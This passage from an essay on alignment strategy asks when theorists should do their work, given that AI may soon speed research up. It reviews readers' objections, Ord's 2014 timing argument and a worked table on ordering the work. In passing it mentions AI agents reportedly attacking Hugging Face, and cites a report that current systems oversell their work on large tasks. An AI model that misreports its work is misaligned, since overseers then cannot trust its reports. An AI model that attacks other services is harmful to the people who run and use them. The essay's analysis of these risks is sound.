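Several readers thought Nesov's argument rested on an AI that nobody should trust. One said the whole idea depends on a big "if", that people can be confident the later AI really wants to help. Another, Kabir Kumar, said it was a mistake to assume that AI able to help greatly with long-term alignment research would have few goals of its own. A reader replied that current AI systems had few goals of their own. That was a reasonable answer in April 2025, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

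An AI can also be a poor assistant without hidden aims. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that current systems oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks, and continuing someone else's unfinished theory is both large and difficult.

Distrust of AI is a strong objection to handing it a vague agenda and accepting what comes back, but a much weaker one when people have already specified the exact question. It is therefore a reason for people to do more of the theory that makes vague questions precise before handing the work to AI.

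The harshest reply came from a reader called Haiku, who thought the argument helped researchers feel better about what they were already doing. Haiku claimed that safety research cannot outpace capabilities research from an equal start, let alone from far behind, and that short timelines very likely mean everyone dies. Haiku also claimed that governance is necessary and sufficient to prevent this, and more tractable than technical alignment. Haiku gave no evidence for these claims, but together they form a coherent version of premise 6, close to MIRI's. However, if governance did delay superintelligence, slow theoretical work would have the time it needs, so someone confident that governance will succeed would want theorists working already. Haiku's case against theory is strongest if governance will probably fail without more people, and if theorists would be good at governance work.

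### What to do before crunch time

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when different kinds of work are most valuable. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People understand distant threats poorly, so early research may address the wrong danger, or the right danger in the wrong way. Someone else might also have done the work anyway, or done it more easily with later tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

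Ord gave four reasons to act early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens, and so does learning a lasting skill. Some early work also brings in more labour later, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of their work. The fourth reason was serial depth, or serial research time. He was least certain about this one, because examples from business suggested that work needs to start only a couple of years ahead. He advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He allowed some early research if it showed whether a risk was real or gave the field academic credibility.

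That decade ended in 2024. When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the best-known forecasts now give dates within a few years. People can see what powerful AI will probably look like much better than they could in 2014, so his main reason for waiting has become weaker. His point about later tools has become much stronger, because AI systems that do research may be the best tool theorists ever have. A theorist in 2026 needs to ask which parts of the work AI will make easy, not whether to wait in general.

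The commenter who favoured oversight suggested three kinds of problem to work on before crunch time.

- Problems people have to solve before AI can speed up research safely and usefully, which for him meant scalable oversight.
- Problems that will be hard for AI to speed up, such as very conceptual work and policy.
- Problems that a few years of hard work could turn from hard to speed up into easy to speed up. His example was ARC's theoretical work.

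His list omits work that AI will soon do well without human preparation, and a calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a theory needs fifteen years of work at human pace, AI arrives in three years, and the window after that lasts one year. Suppose also that AI will do 90% of the work 50 times as fast as people but cannot speed up the other 10%, which takes a year and a half, and that people can do the parts in any order.

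| What theorists do in the three years before arrival | Human-pace work left at arrival | Work left that AI can speed up | Time needed after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 years | 13.5 years | about 21 months |
| The part AI will be good at | 1.5 years | 10.5 years | about 21 months |
| An even mixture | 1.2 years | 10.8 years | about 17 months |
| The part AI will be bad at, then some of the rest | none | 12 years | about 3 months |

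Only the last plan finishes within the window. Spending three years on the part AI will be good at saves less than a month, because AI would have done that work in about three weeks. The last plan would still succeed if the slow part made up as much as a quarter of the whole theory. This effect is much larger than any the additive model predicts, and it comes entirely from choosing the right three years of work.

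In real theory work, the slow and fast parts often alternate, because theorists discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it. Some of the slow part, such as checking what the AI has done, has to wait until later. The table therefore shows the most that good ordering could achieve. The commenter who wanted a framework for verification noticed the same pattern, and said that handing work over to AI favours long-term approaches in which people can do the hard part first.

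For ARC, the hard part is defining what counts as a good estimate of a rare failure. AI could then search for a procedure that produces such estimates. In agent foundations, the hard part is stating what a satisfactory account of an agent's choices would have to explain, and recording why earlier accounts failed. Both fields also need some people who know the subject well enough to recognise a convincing wrong answer.

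People can leave most of the rest for later. AI already proves some precise statements that mathematicians had failed to prove, so a theorist who spends 2027 on a difficult lemma may find that AI could have proved it in an afternoon. Translating finished arguments into Lean and searching the literature can wait for the same reason. Jurkovic similarly advised delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work, but he noted that their results may be especially persuasive to the people who will decide what AI works on. A small working demonstration of ARC's method might therefore be worth building early, even though AI could build it faster later.

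Some safety researchers think it is worth spending months now to save days or even hours at crunch time, because there may be very few researchers then and their time will be extremely scarce. Critics answer that people who practise on weak substitutes for dangerous AI may enter crunch time overconfident in wrong ideas. Theorists run the same risk if they prepare only their favourite agenda. They can reduce this risk by writing down, alongside each definition, what would persuade them to abandon it.
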